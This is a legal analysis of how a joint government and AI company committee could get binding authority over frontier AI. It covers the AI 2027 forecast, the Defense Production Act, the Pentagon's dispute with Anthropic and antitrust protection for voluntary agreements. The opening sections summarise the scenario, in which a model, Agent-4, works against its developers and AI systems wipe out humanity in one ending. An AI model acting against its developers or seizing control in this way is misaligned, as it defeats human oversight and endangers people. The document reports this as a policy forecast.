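# Legal authority for a joint US government and AI company body that decides on frontier AI

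## The committee in AI 2027 and the legal questions it raises

A joint body is a committee on which US government officials and executives of artificial intelligence companies vote on how companies train, use and release frontier AI, meaning the most capable models of the day. The companies that train those models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier labs. Making decisions jointly would be unusual in American law, where officials normally regulate companies or buy from them, and executives normally lobby officials or advise them. It also isn't obvious that anyone would have to obey the committee's decisions.

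*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) puts such a committee at the center of a forecast about advanced AI, written as a month-by-month story. The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit, published it in April 2025. Vice President JD Vance read it, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The writers present the story as a prediction and reject many of the choices their characters make. In November 2025 they added a note to the web version explaining that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI and that their median estimates were somewhat later. By July 2026, as Axios reported, the group was proposing to delay superintelligence (AI far beyond the best humans) until 2040. The committee in the story is therefore a guess about what a government might do under pressure, and nobody drafted it as a legal design.

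### What the committee decides

OpenBrain, the fictional lab that leads the field in the story, is three to nine months ahead of its rivals. Its dealings with the government begin in late 2026, when the Department of Defense hires it for cyber work, data analysis and research under an "other transaction" agreement. This kind of contract lets the department pay for research and prototypes outside most ordinary purchasing rules. The contract carries a DX rating, the highest priority the department can put on an order. As the models improve, officials add security requirements to the same contract in February 2027, then in May a demand that everyone who works on OpenBrain's models hold a security clearance within two months.

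In AI 2027, the committee is formed in October 2027, after OpenBrain's researchers find signs that the company's newest model, Agent-4, is working against them. A whistleblower leaks their memo to the *New York Times*, and Congress issues subpoenas. The White House responds by expanding the contract to set up an Oversight Committee, which Kokotajlo and colleagues describe as a "joint management committee" with several government employees alongside the company's leaders.

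The committee must first decide whether OpenBrain should keep using Agent-4 internally, and the story splits into two endings depending on the vote. In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue, and the resulting AI systems wipe out humanity in 2030. In the "slowdown" ending, it votes 6–4 to slow down and reassess, and humans keep control. If the same ten people vote in both endings, the results differ by two members changing sides.

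In the slowdown ending, the president then negotiates with the leaders of the other labs, who agree to a soft form of nationalization in return for concessions. He uses the Defense Production Act (DPA), a 1950 statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defense, to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five leading rivals and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The committee grows to include five to ten technology executives, some from the absorbed companies, and five to ten government officials, including the president.

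Both endings contain other large decisions, and the committee does not make all of them.

| Decision | Ending | Who makes it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to keep using Agent-4 | Both | The committee, 6–4 each time |
| Shutting Agent-4 down for good | Slowdown | OpenBrain's leadership, once it has enough evidence |
| Refusing China's offer of a mutual pause | Race | The president, urged on by OpenBrain's leadership |
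| Moving the rivals' computing power to OpenBrain | Slowdown | The president, after a deal with the rivals' leaders |
| Changing the Spec, the document that sets out how the AI should behave | Slowdown | The full committee must sign off |
| Choosing a strategy toward China | Slowdown | The president, after consulting his advisers and the committee |
| How much AI help election candidates get | Slowdown | The committee, which gives both major parties equal access |

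The committee only advises on strategy toward China, but it decides what to do about Agent-4. This difference matters because US law treats a group that advises officials far more leniently than one that exercises government power.

### Where the story leaves the law unstated

AI 2027 covers the committee's legal basis in a single footnote, which says that the government creates the committee by amending the existing Defense Department contract. In an earlier footnote, Kokotajlo and colleagues admit that they are not at all confident this type of contract is the most likely way to do it, and say they chose it to be concrete. That is fair in a forecast, but it leaves most of the legal work undone.

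AI 2027 does not describe what the amendment obliges OpenBrain to do after a vote or what happens if the chief executive ignores the result, and it doesn't mention any approval by the company's board of directors or shareholders. It reports 6–4 votes but doesn't list the members, so readers cannot tell whether officials or executives held the majority, whether the committee had only ten members, or what a 5–5 tie would have meant. The later rule that changes to the Spec need "sign-off from the full Oversight Committee" is also ambiguous, since it could require a majority at a full meeting or give every member a veto.

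In AI 2027, the White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive but backs off because employees protest. Being a customer, even a very large one, would not give the White House a general right to dismiss a supplier's chief executive. It would need some other legal authority, which AI 2027 does not specify.

AI 2027 is more candid about the DPA. In August 2027, before the committee exists, the White House draws up a contingency plan to take the trailing companies' datacenters and give them to OpenBrain. AI 2027 says that if the companies' chief executives resisted, the result would be "a huge political and legal nightmare". The race ending does not return to the plan. In the slowdown ending, the president does use the DPA, but the rivals' leaders have agreed not to sue and to accept token payments for their computing power, and they get places in the merged project. AI 2027 says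 this cooperation makes the move legally and politically possible, but it names no section of the statute. The scenario is closer to a merger approved by the president than to a test of what the DPA can compel.

### Four questions to ask of any joint body

A vote has legal force only if someone can answer four questions about it.

1. Where does the power come from?
2. Who may hold a vote?
3. Whom does the vote bind?
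4. Who can challenge it?

The legal source of the committee's power limits what it can do. An order issued under a statute can't go beyond what the statute authorizes, and a promise in a contract binds only the parties who made it.

Voting rights raise different problems for company executives and government officials. The Constitution prescribes how the government must appoint anyone who holds a continuing federal office with significant authority, and an executive who joins from a frontier lab has not gone through that process. Courts have also objected to arrangements that give private parties government power over others without government supervision. An official's vote on a company's internal business raises the question of what entitles the government to a say in the company's management.

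A joint committee's vote might be meant to bind the lab, its rivals, or the government. The committee of October 2027 is based on a contract between OpenBrain and the Defense Department, so its votes bind at most those two. It could not have ordered a competitor to stop training a model. Binding the government is difficult because a president who dislikes a result can instruct the officials on the committee to reopen it, and the government can usually leave a contract if it is willing to pay.

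A company that loses its computing power can sue, and in some circumstances its shareholders can too. Congress can hold hearings, cut off money or pass a new law. AI 2027 dismisses both Congress and the courts in a footnote as too slow, too divided or deferential to the president, and too poorly informed. This seems too hasty about the courts, since a judge can freeze a government order within days when someone asks. But someone has to know about the order and want to fight it, and in the slowdown ending the president has given the people with the best case something in return for their cooperation.

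### Statutes, executive orders, contracts and charters

A statute is a law that both houses of Congress pass and the president signs, or that Congress passes over the president's veto. It binds everyone it covers, whether or not they agreed to it, and can set fines or prison terms for violations. It can also authorize an official to issue orders that private companies must follow. Of the four instruments, only a statute could by itself require every frontier lab in the country to follow a committee's vote, though it must still comply with the Constitution.

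An executive order is a written directive from the president to the executive branch, whose officials follow it because they work for him. It binds private companies only where a statute or the Constitution gives him that power. President Trump, for example, imposed tariffs by executive order, relying on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets the president regulate imports in an emergency. In *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026), the U.S. Supreme Court held 6–3 that the statute does not authorize tariffs. The importers won many months after they had started paying. By then, the government had collected more than $200 billion, according to The Regulatory Review's *The Tariff Case and the Major Questions Doctrine* (2026).

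A president could immediately announce a joint body and order officials to attend its meetings and carry out its decisions within their existing powers. But signing the order that created the body would not be enough to make a lab obey it. *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (The News International, 2026) reported that Trump announced a federal "Super Intelligence Force" in October 2026 without saying what powers it would have.

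A contract binds only the parties that consent to it, so a rival that never signed owes nothing under it. If one side breaks the contract, the other can sue, but courts usually award money and are more reluctant to order performance. The government can also stop paying or take its business elsewhere. Changing a contract ordinarily requires both parties' agreement unless its terms already let one side make changes, so OpenBrain had to agree to its own Oversight Committee or to have agreed earlier to terms that permitted it. In the story, OpenBrain has a motive to agree because it regards the executive branch as basically the only actor that can stop it and wants to stay on good terms.

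A company's charter is the founding document that its organizers file with a state. Together with the state's corporate law, it determines who controls the company internally. Usually, shareholders elect a board of directors to manage the company. A charter can depart from this, for instance by creating a special class of shares whose holder must approve certain decisions, but amending it generally requires a vote of both the board and the shareholders. If a chief executive signs a contract promising to follow an outside committee's decisions about the company's most important product, the directors may have given away a responsibility that is legally theirs, and shareholders may sue. A charter amendment would give the committee a stronger legal basis within that company, but it would not bind other AI companies.

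A statute might authorize the contract, and the contract might require a change to the charter. A joint body with substantial authority would probably need some such combination of these instruments.

### The major questions doctrine

If the president claimed that an existing statute already let him enforce the committee's votes, the claim would face the major questions doctrine. Under this doctrine, an agency needs clear authorization from Congress to claim a power of vast economic or political significance. The idea is older, but the Supreme Court did not use the term in a majority opinion until 2022, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Major Questions Doctrine*. A separate Congressional Research Service briefing says the Court has rejected agencies' claims to such powers when Congress had not clearly granted them. The reasoning is that Congress does not grant enormous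 powers through vague or minor provisions.

A power to halt a leading lab's best model, or to move half a dozen companies' computing power into one company, would very likely meet the first condition. The dispute would then be about the second condition, and general wording in an old statute is weak support for such a power.

The doctrine's strength against a president, as opposed to an agency, is less certain. Carolina Journal's *SCOTUS rules Trump cannot impose tariffs using emergency powers law* reported that Justice Gorsuch applied it to the president directly in the tariff case, writing that he must identify clear statutory authority for the extraordinary power he claims. Chief Justice Roberts wrote that the doctrine applies even to emergency statutes and to matters connected to foreign affairs, the grounds a government would cite for urgent action on AI. But only Gorsuch and Justice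 Barrett joined Roberts on this point, according to Reason (2026), while the three other justices in the majority filed a separate concurring opinion. The Regulatory Review concluded that the doctrine now looks "more tenuous". A lab fighting an order would therefore be wise to argue also that the statute, read in the ordinary way, does not grant the power.

### Votes that people follow anyway

A committee vote without legal force can still have a large effect if the company and the president both choose to follow it. The committee works this way in most of *AI 2027*. OpenBrain acts on the committee's 6–4 vote and the president accepts this, so no court reviews it. In the slowdown ending, the committee also gains a way to enforce its decisions that doesn't depend on law. It rewrites the Spec so that the AI systems give its formally approved orders priority over those of any individual project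 leader. These systems then carry out the committee's decisions whether or not a court would enforce them.

Something milder than the committee in AI 2027 has already appeared in real life. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reports that multiple AI executives believe the government expects early access to their new models and steady consultation before major launches, whether or not any rule requires it. The article finds it unclear who has the authority to decide whether a lab may release a frontier model. In the meantime, companies that depend on the government for contracts and permits have good reason to go along with these expectations.

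This arrangement lasts only as long as its members agree to it. A new chief executive or a new president might disagree. A rival that never had a seat on the committee has no reason to comply, and enforcing a decision against it would require a statute or a signed contract.

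## Compulsory orders under the Defense Production Act

The DPA comes closest of any statute now in force to letting the government impose a joint body's vote on a company that disagrees. It lets the president order a private company to do work it has turned down, and anyone who willfully refuses can go to prison. *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency* (Phillips, 2026) reports that in September 2026 President Trump named the DPA among the laws that he said already let the government rein in threats from AI. It also reports experts' warning that nobody had ever tested such tools on frontier models.

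### The threat against Anthropic

The Pentagon came close to testing this in February 2026. On February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and gave him until that Friday to accept the Pentagon's terms for using Claude, the company's frontier model. Hegseth warned that if Anthropic refused, the government would use the DPA to compel it to provide the technology.

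The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can’t Do to Anthropic*, traced the dispute to Anthropic's contract, in which the Pentagon had originally agreed not to use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. But in January 2026 Hegseth issued a memorandum directing that, within 180 days, all the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Other leading labs had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work, and Elon Musk's xAI had accepted them for classified work.

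There is no public sign that a DPA order followed. The Pentagon instead labeled Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Ma, 2026, *Trump vows to create an 'AI Force' and nods to justice system*). This formal finding lets the government exclude a supplier from federal contracts on security grounds. Rozenshtein had already pointed out that the two measures are hard to reconcile, since a DPA order assumes that national defense needs the supplier's technology. Because Hegseth never carried out the threat, no court has ruled on what he could have demanded.

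### What Title I allows

The DPA has three working parts. Title I contains the power to compel companies, Title III lets the government offer them loans, purchases and other incentives, and Title VII contains general provisions, including a power to demand information. Rozenshtein inferred from the reporting that Hegseth meant Title I.

An agency issues a priority order under Title I by marking a contract with a rating and a delivery date, usually under the Defense Priorities and Allocations System, a set of Commerce Department regulations. The supplier must then fill that contract before its unrated work. OpenBrain's DX rating in *AI 2027* comes from this system, in which DX orders take priority over the more common DO orders. The president can also require a company to accept a contract if he finds it capable of doing the work. Agencies use ratings routinely, including for software and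 IT services, and Rozenshtein considers that use well established.

An allocation order controls how materials, services or facilities are divided up. The president may allocate them "in such manner, upon such conditions, and to such extent" as he thinks necessary or appropriate for national defense. During the Korean War, the government used this power to ration aluminum and copper between military and civilian producers. The first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it during the pandemic to redirect medical supplies to domestic needs. Under the Commerce regulations, an allocation order can require a company to reserve capacity for defense orders or cap how much of a material goes to a particular use. It can also take the form of a directive, which may tell a company to stop making something, to stop using certain facilities or to divert them to another purpose. Directives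 matter most for a joint body because a decision to pause a model would require a company to stop an activity.

The Act's allocation power is broadly worded, but the government has barely used it since the Korean War, according to James Baker, a former chief judge of the US Court of Appeals for the Armed Forces.

Allocation also requires the president to make two findings. The first is that a material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense. The second is that, without controls, meeting defense needs would disrupt the civilian market badly enough to cause appreciable hardship. The Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes these findings as a condition on Title I as a whole. The statute is narrower and requires them only for controlling a material's general distribution in the marketplace, which an ordinary priority order doesn't do.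 Rationing the country's AI chips would clearly require the findings, while a directive to a single lab might not. The scarcity finding also suits chips better than models, because a lab can copy a trained model at almost no cost but the computing power to run it is scarce.

Under section 700.13 of the Commerce regulations, a company may refuse a rated order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for a product it doesn't supply or a service it doesn't perform. It can also refuse to sell something that it makes only for its own use and hasn't sold in the past two years. But Commerce, another department of the same administration, can override these exceptions within whatever limits the statute sets.

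Title I also restricts hoarding. The U.S. Code's *Hoarding of designated scarce materials* bars anyone from accumulating more than their business reasonably needs of a material the president has designated as scarce. A president could designate AI chips, but a lab that runs its chips day and night could easily show a business need for them.

The maximum penalty for willfully disobeying a Title I order is a $10,000 fine, a year in prison or both, according to the U.S. Code. The fine is trivial for a frontier lab, but a prison term would be serious for its executives. The government can also ask a court for an injunction, and a company that defies the injunction is in contempt of court.

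Under section 707 of the DPA, companies owe no damages or penalties for anything that results from obeying a DPA order, even if a court later strikes the order down. So if a priority order for the Pentagon slows down a lab's service to its other customers, those customers can't recover their losses from the lab. But in *Hercules Inc. v. United States* (1996), chemical companies that had made the herbicide Agent Orange under DPA orders during the Vietnam War asked the government to reimburse them for their settlement with veterans who had sued them. The Supreme Court refused, because section 707 is a defense against lawsuits and doesn't oblige the government to cover a company's costs.

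### Supplying the existing model

Anthropic would have had few grounds to object if the Pentagon had wanted only the Claude that other customers get, on the same terms but sooner. A priority order can require that if it promotes national defense, which the DPA defines to include military and energy production, homeland security, space and the protection of critical infrastructure.

An official could use the uncontroversial power to place rated orders to slow down a lab's next model without mentioning the model. Frontier labs divide a limited amount of computing power among customers, research and training new models, so a large enough rated order would use up capacity that the lab had planned to spend on training. A judge who saw that the order's real purpose was to slow down the model might well object.

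### Supplying it without usage limits

Rozenshtein thought the Pentagon most likely wanted the same model without the contract's restrictions. In that case, the main question in dispute is whether Claude without those restrictions is the same product or a new one.

The government would argue that the product is the same because only the contract changes, not the model or its capabilities. Anthropic would argue that its restrictions are part of the service it sells, and that it doesn't sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. If Anthropic is right, it could refuse a rated order because it doesn't supply the product requested or because the Pentagon won't accept its regular terms, unless Commerce overrode the refusal.

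The government could avoid some of this by using an allocation order, because the statute lets the president set conditions on how services are distributed. But it isn't clear that this power also lets him remove the seller's conditions. Title I also contains one exception for a type of weapon, which prevents the government from making a private company help with chemical or biological warfare unless the president, or a cabinet-level official he designates, authorizes it. The government could argue that Congress knew how to protect companies from military work they find abhorrent, and chose not to do so for autonomous weapons or surveillance.

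Charlie Bullock, who has analyzed how the DPA applies to AI, thinks neither side's argument is "a slam dunk". Rozenshtein thinks the breadth of the allocation language arguably favors the government. That seems right for an allocation order, but if the government used a rated order, Anthropic could cite a regulation that partly supports its position.

### Retraining the model or handing over its weights

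The Pentagon could have gone further and demanded that Anthropic retrain Claude to remove the restrictions it learned in training. A retrained model looks much more like a new product. The government's best textual argument is that the DPA defines "services" to include developing a critical technology item, which could cover retraining.

Whether Title I reaches products that a company doesn't already make has long been disputed. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said that it does. In 2020, Trump used the DPA to push General Motors, a carmaker, to produce ventilators, but the company didn't challenge him in court, so no judge decided whether he could. Baker argues that Congress needed to give the president this power clearly and didn't. The major questions doctrine supports that argument, although Congress did write the DPA to direct private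 industry, which isn't true of the emergency law behind Trump's tariffs. Anthropic would have trouble claiming that adapting a model for the government is a service it never performs, because it has sold special versions of Claude to national security agencies since 2025.

Rozenshtein compares forced retraining to the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. In one of those cases, a magistrate judge in New York refused the government's request because Congress had chosen not to give it that authority. The government would have a stronger position under the DPA, because the FBI was relying on the All Writs Act, a procedural law that fills gaps in the powers of courts. But judges might still hesitate to make a company build something so contrary to its product.

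If the government obtained a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, it could run and change the model without the lab's help and would no longer need to order retraining. But most frontier labs sell access to their models and keep the weights to themselves. If ordered to hand over the weights, they could argue that they make them only for their own use, which is a ground for refusing a rated order.

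They could also point out that Congress let the power to seize property lapse. Title II, one of the original DPA's seven titles, let the president requisition materials and property. It expired in 1953 along with three others, according to Neenan and Nicastro (2023), in *The Defense Production Act of 1950*, and Congress repealed all four in 2009. The government could reply that a paid order for a copy isn't a seizure, since the lab keeps the original. But the copy has all the value of the original, so a court would have reason to treat the order as a requisition. If a court upheld the order, the Constitution's rule on compensation for takings would still apply.

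The lapse matters even more for the White House's contingency plan in *AI 2027* to take the trailing companies' datacenters, because no remaining DPA provision would allow it. An allocation order might require those companies to reserve datacenter capacity for OpenBrain's defense work, but they would still own the buildings and chips and would be owed payment for the capacity used.

### Retraining as compelled speech

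The First Amendment stops the government from forcing people to express views they reject. If training a model involves editorial choices, an order to train away Claude's objections to mass surveillance would compel Anthropic to express values it opposes. The argument is strongest for labs that write down the values they want their models to have, as the fictional company OpenBrain does in its Spec in the AI 2027 scenario.

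In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court recognized that some choices about what a social media algorithm shows people are protected expression. Several justices doubted how far the principle extends, and Rozenshtein regards its application to AI training as unsettled. The facts of the Pentagon's case would also make the argument harder for Anthropic, because military staff would use the retrained model out of public view and few people would mistake its output for the company's opinions. Much of what the model did, such as sorting surveillance data, wouldn't look like expression. The First Amendment is a better argument against forced retraining than against an order to lift usage limits, but a lab would be unwise to rely on it alone.

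### The threat as leverage

A lab that received a DPA order would most likely comply under protest and immediately ask a judge for a temporary restraining order, because refusing outright would risk prosecution. But Hegseth could benefit from the DPA without issuing an order or winning in court. As Baker puts it, the possibility that a power exists can be "sufficient leverage to achieve a result through consultation".

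In November 2026, the *Washington Post* reported that Hegseth and other Pentagon leaders had discussed using the threat of the DPA to get Nvidia's board to reinstate Jensen Huang, who had resigned as chief executive. The Pentagon said the discussions "never happened" (Cook, 2026, *Pentagon denies Pete Hegseth floated wartime law to pressure Nvidia*). The DPA doesn't let a president change a private company's personnel (*Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*, The Jerusalem Post), but an administration official told the *Washington Post* that it could force Nvidia to shift production toward less profitable military work. If the report is accurate, officials considered using their power over production to press for a personnel change they couldn't order. The White House in *AI 2027* could have put similar pressure on OpenBrain's board when it wanted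 a new chief executive.

### The power to demand information

Section 705 lets the president obtain information from anyone when he considers it necessary or appropriate for enforcing or administering the DPA. Anyone who refuses can be fined up to $10,000. The government must keep most of what it collects confidential.

President Biden used the Defense Production Act in this way in October 2023. Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required companies developing the most powerful AI models to report on their training, on the results of safety tests in which people try to make a model misbehave, and on who held the models' weights and how the companies protected them. The section didn't require companies to change a model or delay its release.

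Even this drew strong objections. At a House hearing, one member complained that Congress had not authorized the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and twenty state attorneys general also objected. The Mercatus Center, a free-market research group, argued that the order stretched the DPA beyond its text and history, since disclosure has little to do with boosting production, stockpiling or buying goods. This objection has some force, because section 705 exists to help the president carry out the rest of the DPA and doesn't grant a general power to investigate industry. But a president can hardly judge what AI companies could supply for national defense without knowing what they have.

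Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before any court had ruled on the question. Rozenshtein thinks the episode makes it harder for a lab to argue that the DPA doesn't apply to AI at all. Before a vote, members of a joint body could ask an official to use section 705 to demand test results from a lab that had no seat on the body and didn't want to share them. However, the confidentiality rule might stop the official from showing those results to executives from rival companies.

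### The expiry date and the proposed reform

Most of the DPA lapses unless Congress renews it, which Congress has done at least 53 times since 1950, sometimes late. For example, the DPA expired in October 1990, and Congress didn't renew it until August 1991, when it backdated the renewal to cover the gap.

The Act lapsed again in October and November 2025. Congress then extended it to January 30, 2026, and in December 2025 to September 30, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026). A stopgap funding law later moved the date to December 11, 2026, according to its text in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026). The Senate passed that law 90–6 and the House 370–48, as GovCon Wire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts* (2026) reported, and Trump signed it in early September. As of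 December 5, 2026, there was no public sign of a further extension.

If Title I expires before Congress renews it, the government will lose the power to issue new orders under it. Section 707 has no expiry date, so companies that obeyed earlier orders would keep their protection from liability. Congress could backdate a renewal again, but the Constitution forbids punishing people for acts that weren't crimes when they committed them. A lab that refused an order during the gap would therefore be hard to prosecute.

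A House bill, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026 (H.R. 7688), would renew the statute until September 30, 2031. The House Committee on Financial Services approved it 41–0 in April 2026, but by mid-August the Senate had no matching bill. The House bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the current term ends in early January.

H.R. 7688 would narrow Title I. The president can currently use it whenever he considers it necessary or appropriate for national defense. Under the bill, he could use its priority powers only to address a public health emergency, or a national emergency or natural disaster that he has declared. This would be a fairly weak limit for AI, because the president can declare a national emergency himself. But he would have to do so publicly and connect the order to the emergency, which would give a lab something specific to challenge. Hegseth would have had difficulty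 connecting his dispute with Anthropic over contract terms to an emergency.

H.R. 7688 would raise the maximum fine for withholding information to $100,000 and bar the government from using the DPA to acquire 15% or more of a company's shares. It would create a Subcommittee on Emerging Technology under the existing committee of officials that coordinates the DPA. The subcommittee would study technologies, including AI, but couldn't give companies orders. The bill doesn't settle whether the government can compel a lab to retrain a model.

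### From a committee's vote to an order

The DPA gives its powers to the president, who may delegate them to other executive branch officials. He mostly does so through Executive Order 13603, issued in 2012, which divides the Title I powers among cabinet secretaries. The president can easily change this division. *Trump shifts Defense Production Act energy authority to Interior and Energy departments* (2026) reported that in September 2026 Trump let the two departments each use certain energy powers independently. A committee that includes serving company executives isn't an executive branch official, so it couldn't sign a DPA order. Someone with delegated power would have to issue the order after the committee voted.

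The official issuing an order could lawfully treat the committee's vote as advice, but would still have to decide that the order promotes national defense, follow the Commerce regulations and make any required findings. If the president instructed officials to issue whatever order the committee voted for, the executives on the committee would in effect be exercising government power over other companies, and a lab that lost the vote could challenge the order on that ground.

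Title VII of the DPA allows for a reserve of industry executives whom the government can call into temporary service. H.R. 7688 would let its members work on DPA strategy and report to the new subcommittee, but they would do so as temporary government staff rather than as representatives of their companies.

An order's legality under the DPA depends as much on what the committee votes for as on who signs it. Most of the decisions in *AI 2027* are a poor match for the Act.

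| Decision in *AI 2027* | DPA power an official might use | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Stop using Agent-4 inside OpenBrain | Allocation directive | Title I exists to secure supplies for defense, and a pause supplies nothing |
| Change the Spec | Order to perform a development service | Unclear whether Title I covers new products, plus the First Amendment |
| Move rivals' computing power to OpenBrain | Allocation order for datacenter capacity | The two findings, and no power to make the rivals sell |
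| Replace OpenBrain's chief executive | None | The DPA gives no power over a company's personnel |
| Give both parties equal AI help in an election | None that fits | No plausible link to national defense |

The pause is the most important of these and the hardest to judge. The government can issue a directive ordering a company to stop using its facilities for something, but the purpose has always been to free up supplies that national defense needs. The government could argue that a model working against its developers threatens homeland security and critical infrastructure, both of which fall within the DPA's definition of national defense. A judge facing evidence like the OpenBrain researchers' memo might be reluctant to block such an order in the first few days. But the government would need a much clearer statute as a lasting basis for shutting down AI models.

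An order could also be useful when the lab agrees with the vote. A chief executive who pauses a profitable model because a committee asked may face lawsuits from customers and shareholders. If an official turns the request into a DPA order, the company can invoke section 707 as a defense in those lawsuits. A cooperative lab might well ask the government to compel it for this reason.

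## Voluntary agreements under the Defense Production Act

Section 708 of the DPA (50 U.S.C. § 4558) lets the government bring competing companies together to plan for national defense and gives them a defense against antitrust claims over what they agree. A lab that already agrees with a committee's decision may need only this protection, rather than an order, to cooperate with its rivals. Section 708 doesn't force any company to join, but it comes closer than anything else in current law to describing a joint body.

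### The antitrust problem

Suppose the heads of the leading labs agreed among themselves to stop training larger models for six months. Section 1 of the Sherman Act bans agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. When competitors agree to limit what they produce, courts usually treat the agreement as illegal without weighing its benefits. Executives could face up to ten years in prison, and companies could be fined up to $100 million. Customers who lost money could sue for three times their losses.

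The labs would say that they paused for safety. The Supreme Court rejected a similar defense in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had barred its members from bidding against each other on price, arguing that cheap engineering endangers the public, but the Court reasoned that Congress had already decided in favor of competition. A judge might be more lenient toward a short pause on one dangerous kind of model, and might weigh its effects before ruling, but a lab couldn't be sure of that result.

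Sharing safety research is much less risky. Labs already publish a lot of it, and courts weigh the benefits of joint research against any harm to competition. Sharing becomes riskier when the information would help rivals predict each other's plans, such as release dates, prices or the computing power reserved for the next model. Some safety warnings are hard to give without that information. For example, a lab that found a dangerous ability appearing at a certain scale of training would want to know which rivals were about to reach that scale.

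Labs can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would challenge a plan, but customers and state governments can still sue even if the answer is favorable. The section 708 defense applies against the Justice Department, customers and states, in both civil and criminal cases. It doesn't extend to foreign competition law, so labs that sell in Europe would still have to satisfy European regulators.

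### How an agreement comes into force

A voluntary agreement sets the general purpose and rules, and one or more plans of action describe what the companies will do. The government has to initiate the agreement, so the companies can't draft one themselves and claim the defense afterwards.

1. The president finds that conditions exist that "may pose a direct threat to the national defense" or its preparedness programs.
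2. The president, or a Senate-confirmed official to whom he has delegated the power, consults the companies. A delegated official must first consult the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share the enforcement of federal antitrust law, at least ten days ahead. The official also needs the Attorney General's approval to begin.
3. The official or a delegate chairs the drafting meetings, which the Attorney General and the FTC's chairman, or their delegates, also attend. The government announces each meeting at least seven days ahead and keeps a verbatim transcript.
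4. The official who will run the agreement, known as its sponsor, certifies in writing that it is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
5. The Attorney General, after consulting the FTC's chairman, finds that no less anticompetitive arrangement could reasonably achieve the purpose, and publishes that finding.

Each plan of action needs its own certification and finding. An agreement or plan lasts five years, and the sponsor and the Attorney General can renew it for five more.

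The Attorney General can therefore block an agreement at two points, before the talks and before it takes effect, while the FTC only has a right to be consulted. But the Attorney General works for the president and is unlikely to refuse something the president badly wants, which weakens this check.

The official can skip the ten-day consultation if the president personally determines that an agreement is necessary after an event that "degrades or destroys critical infrastructure". This emergency exception would rarely help with AI. It would apply after an AI system had damaged the power grid, but not if developers only feared that their model could do so.

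### Meetings, records and the public

A federal employee must attend every meeting held to carry out an agreement, and the sponsor must notify the Attorney General, the FTC and Congress in writing before each one. Companies must keep their records and let the sponsor, the Attorney General and the FTC inspect them. The public may attend a meeting unless the sponsor finds that it will cover certain protected matters, such as classified information or trade secrets. The sponsor can publish notice of a closed meeting up to ten days afterwards.

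Most meetings about frontier AI could probably be closed to the public, but Congress would still receive written notice of each one. *AI 2027* describes members of Congress subpoenaing OpenBrain. Had a section 708 committee been in place, they would have had written notice of each of its meetings. Anyone who thinks the sponsor has wrongly closed a meeting or withheld a record can ask the federal district court in Washington, D.C., to intervene. The judge decides the question afresh, and the government has to justify the secrecy.

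These rules replace those of the Federal Advisory Committee Act, which governs groups of outsiders who advise officials. Section 708 exempts the initial consultations from that Act, and it exempts activity under an approved agreement only while that activity follows the section's requirements.

### What the two defenses cover

A company that claims the antitrust defense has to prove that it followed section 708, its regulations and the terms of the agreement. If it was already carrying out the agreement, it must also show that the agreement or a plan of action covered what it did, so a vague plan is risky for the companies that sign it. The defense fails if the other side shows that the company acted for the purpose of violating antitrust law.

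It also fails unless the president or his designee "authorized and actively supervised" the agreement. In *Patrick v. Burget* (1988), a case about state regulation, the Supreme Court interpreted similar words to require that officials have and use the power to review private parties' decisions. A court might well read section 708 the same way, in which case having an official attend the meetings and approve everything wouldn't be enough.

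Section 708 also gives companies a defense against claims for breach of contract. It applies if the breach was caused mainly by something the company did during an emergency to carry out the agreement, and the company must still do what it can to limit the customer's losses. The section doesn't define "emergency", so a lab that withdrew a model from paying customers as a precaution couldn't be sure of this protection. Neither defense applies when a shareholder sues the directors for giving up revenue. Section 707, which protects companies that obey a DPA order, is broader on both points.

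### FEMA's pandemic agreement

In 2020, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used a voluntary agreement under section 708 to coordinate supplies of masks, gowns, drugs and other medical goods. It was the only new voluntary agreement any agency created between fiscal years 2018 and 2024, according to *Defense Production Act* by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

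FEMA's *Voluntary Agreement Under Section 708 of the Defense Production Act* (2020) set up a committee of a FEMA chairperson, representatives of federal agencies, and companies or other private organizations that FEMA had invited. AdvaMed, a trade association for medical device makers, had publicly asked to be a party, but a FEMA spokesperson told MedTech Dive only that the agency would invite relevant organizations. Section 708 limits a sponsor's choice of participants by requiring them to be reasonably representative of their industry.

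The agreement made the members "jointly responsible for developing all decisions" needed to carry it out, but it had no voting rules and left the decisions themselves, including how to divide scarce supplies, to the chairperson's "sole discretion". Either FEMA or the Attorney General could change the agreement or expel a company after consulting the other and the FTC's chairman.

Sub-committees did the detailed work. FEMA's *Plan of Action To Establish a National Strategy* (2020), which covered protective equipment, created five: one to estimate how much equipment the country needed, and one each for respirators, gloves, gowns, and eye and face coverings. The companies could help FEMA assess who needed what, but FEMA made the final allocation decisions and could allocate supplies only during an acute shortage that the market was unlikely to fix.

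FEMA also tried to limit what companies learned about each other. They would generally send sensitive data, such as prices, costs and production capacity, to FEMA, which would combine it and remove the names before passing it on. Companies would share such data directly with each other only when necessary and under FEMA's close supervision. A company that left the agreement would have to set aside the data it had received and delete whatever the law didn't require it to keep.

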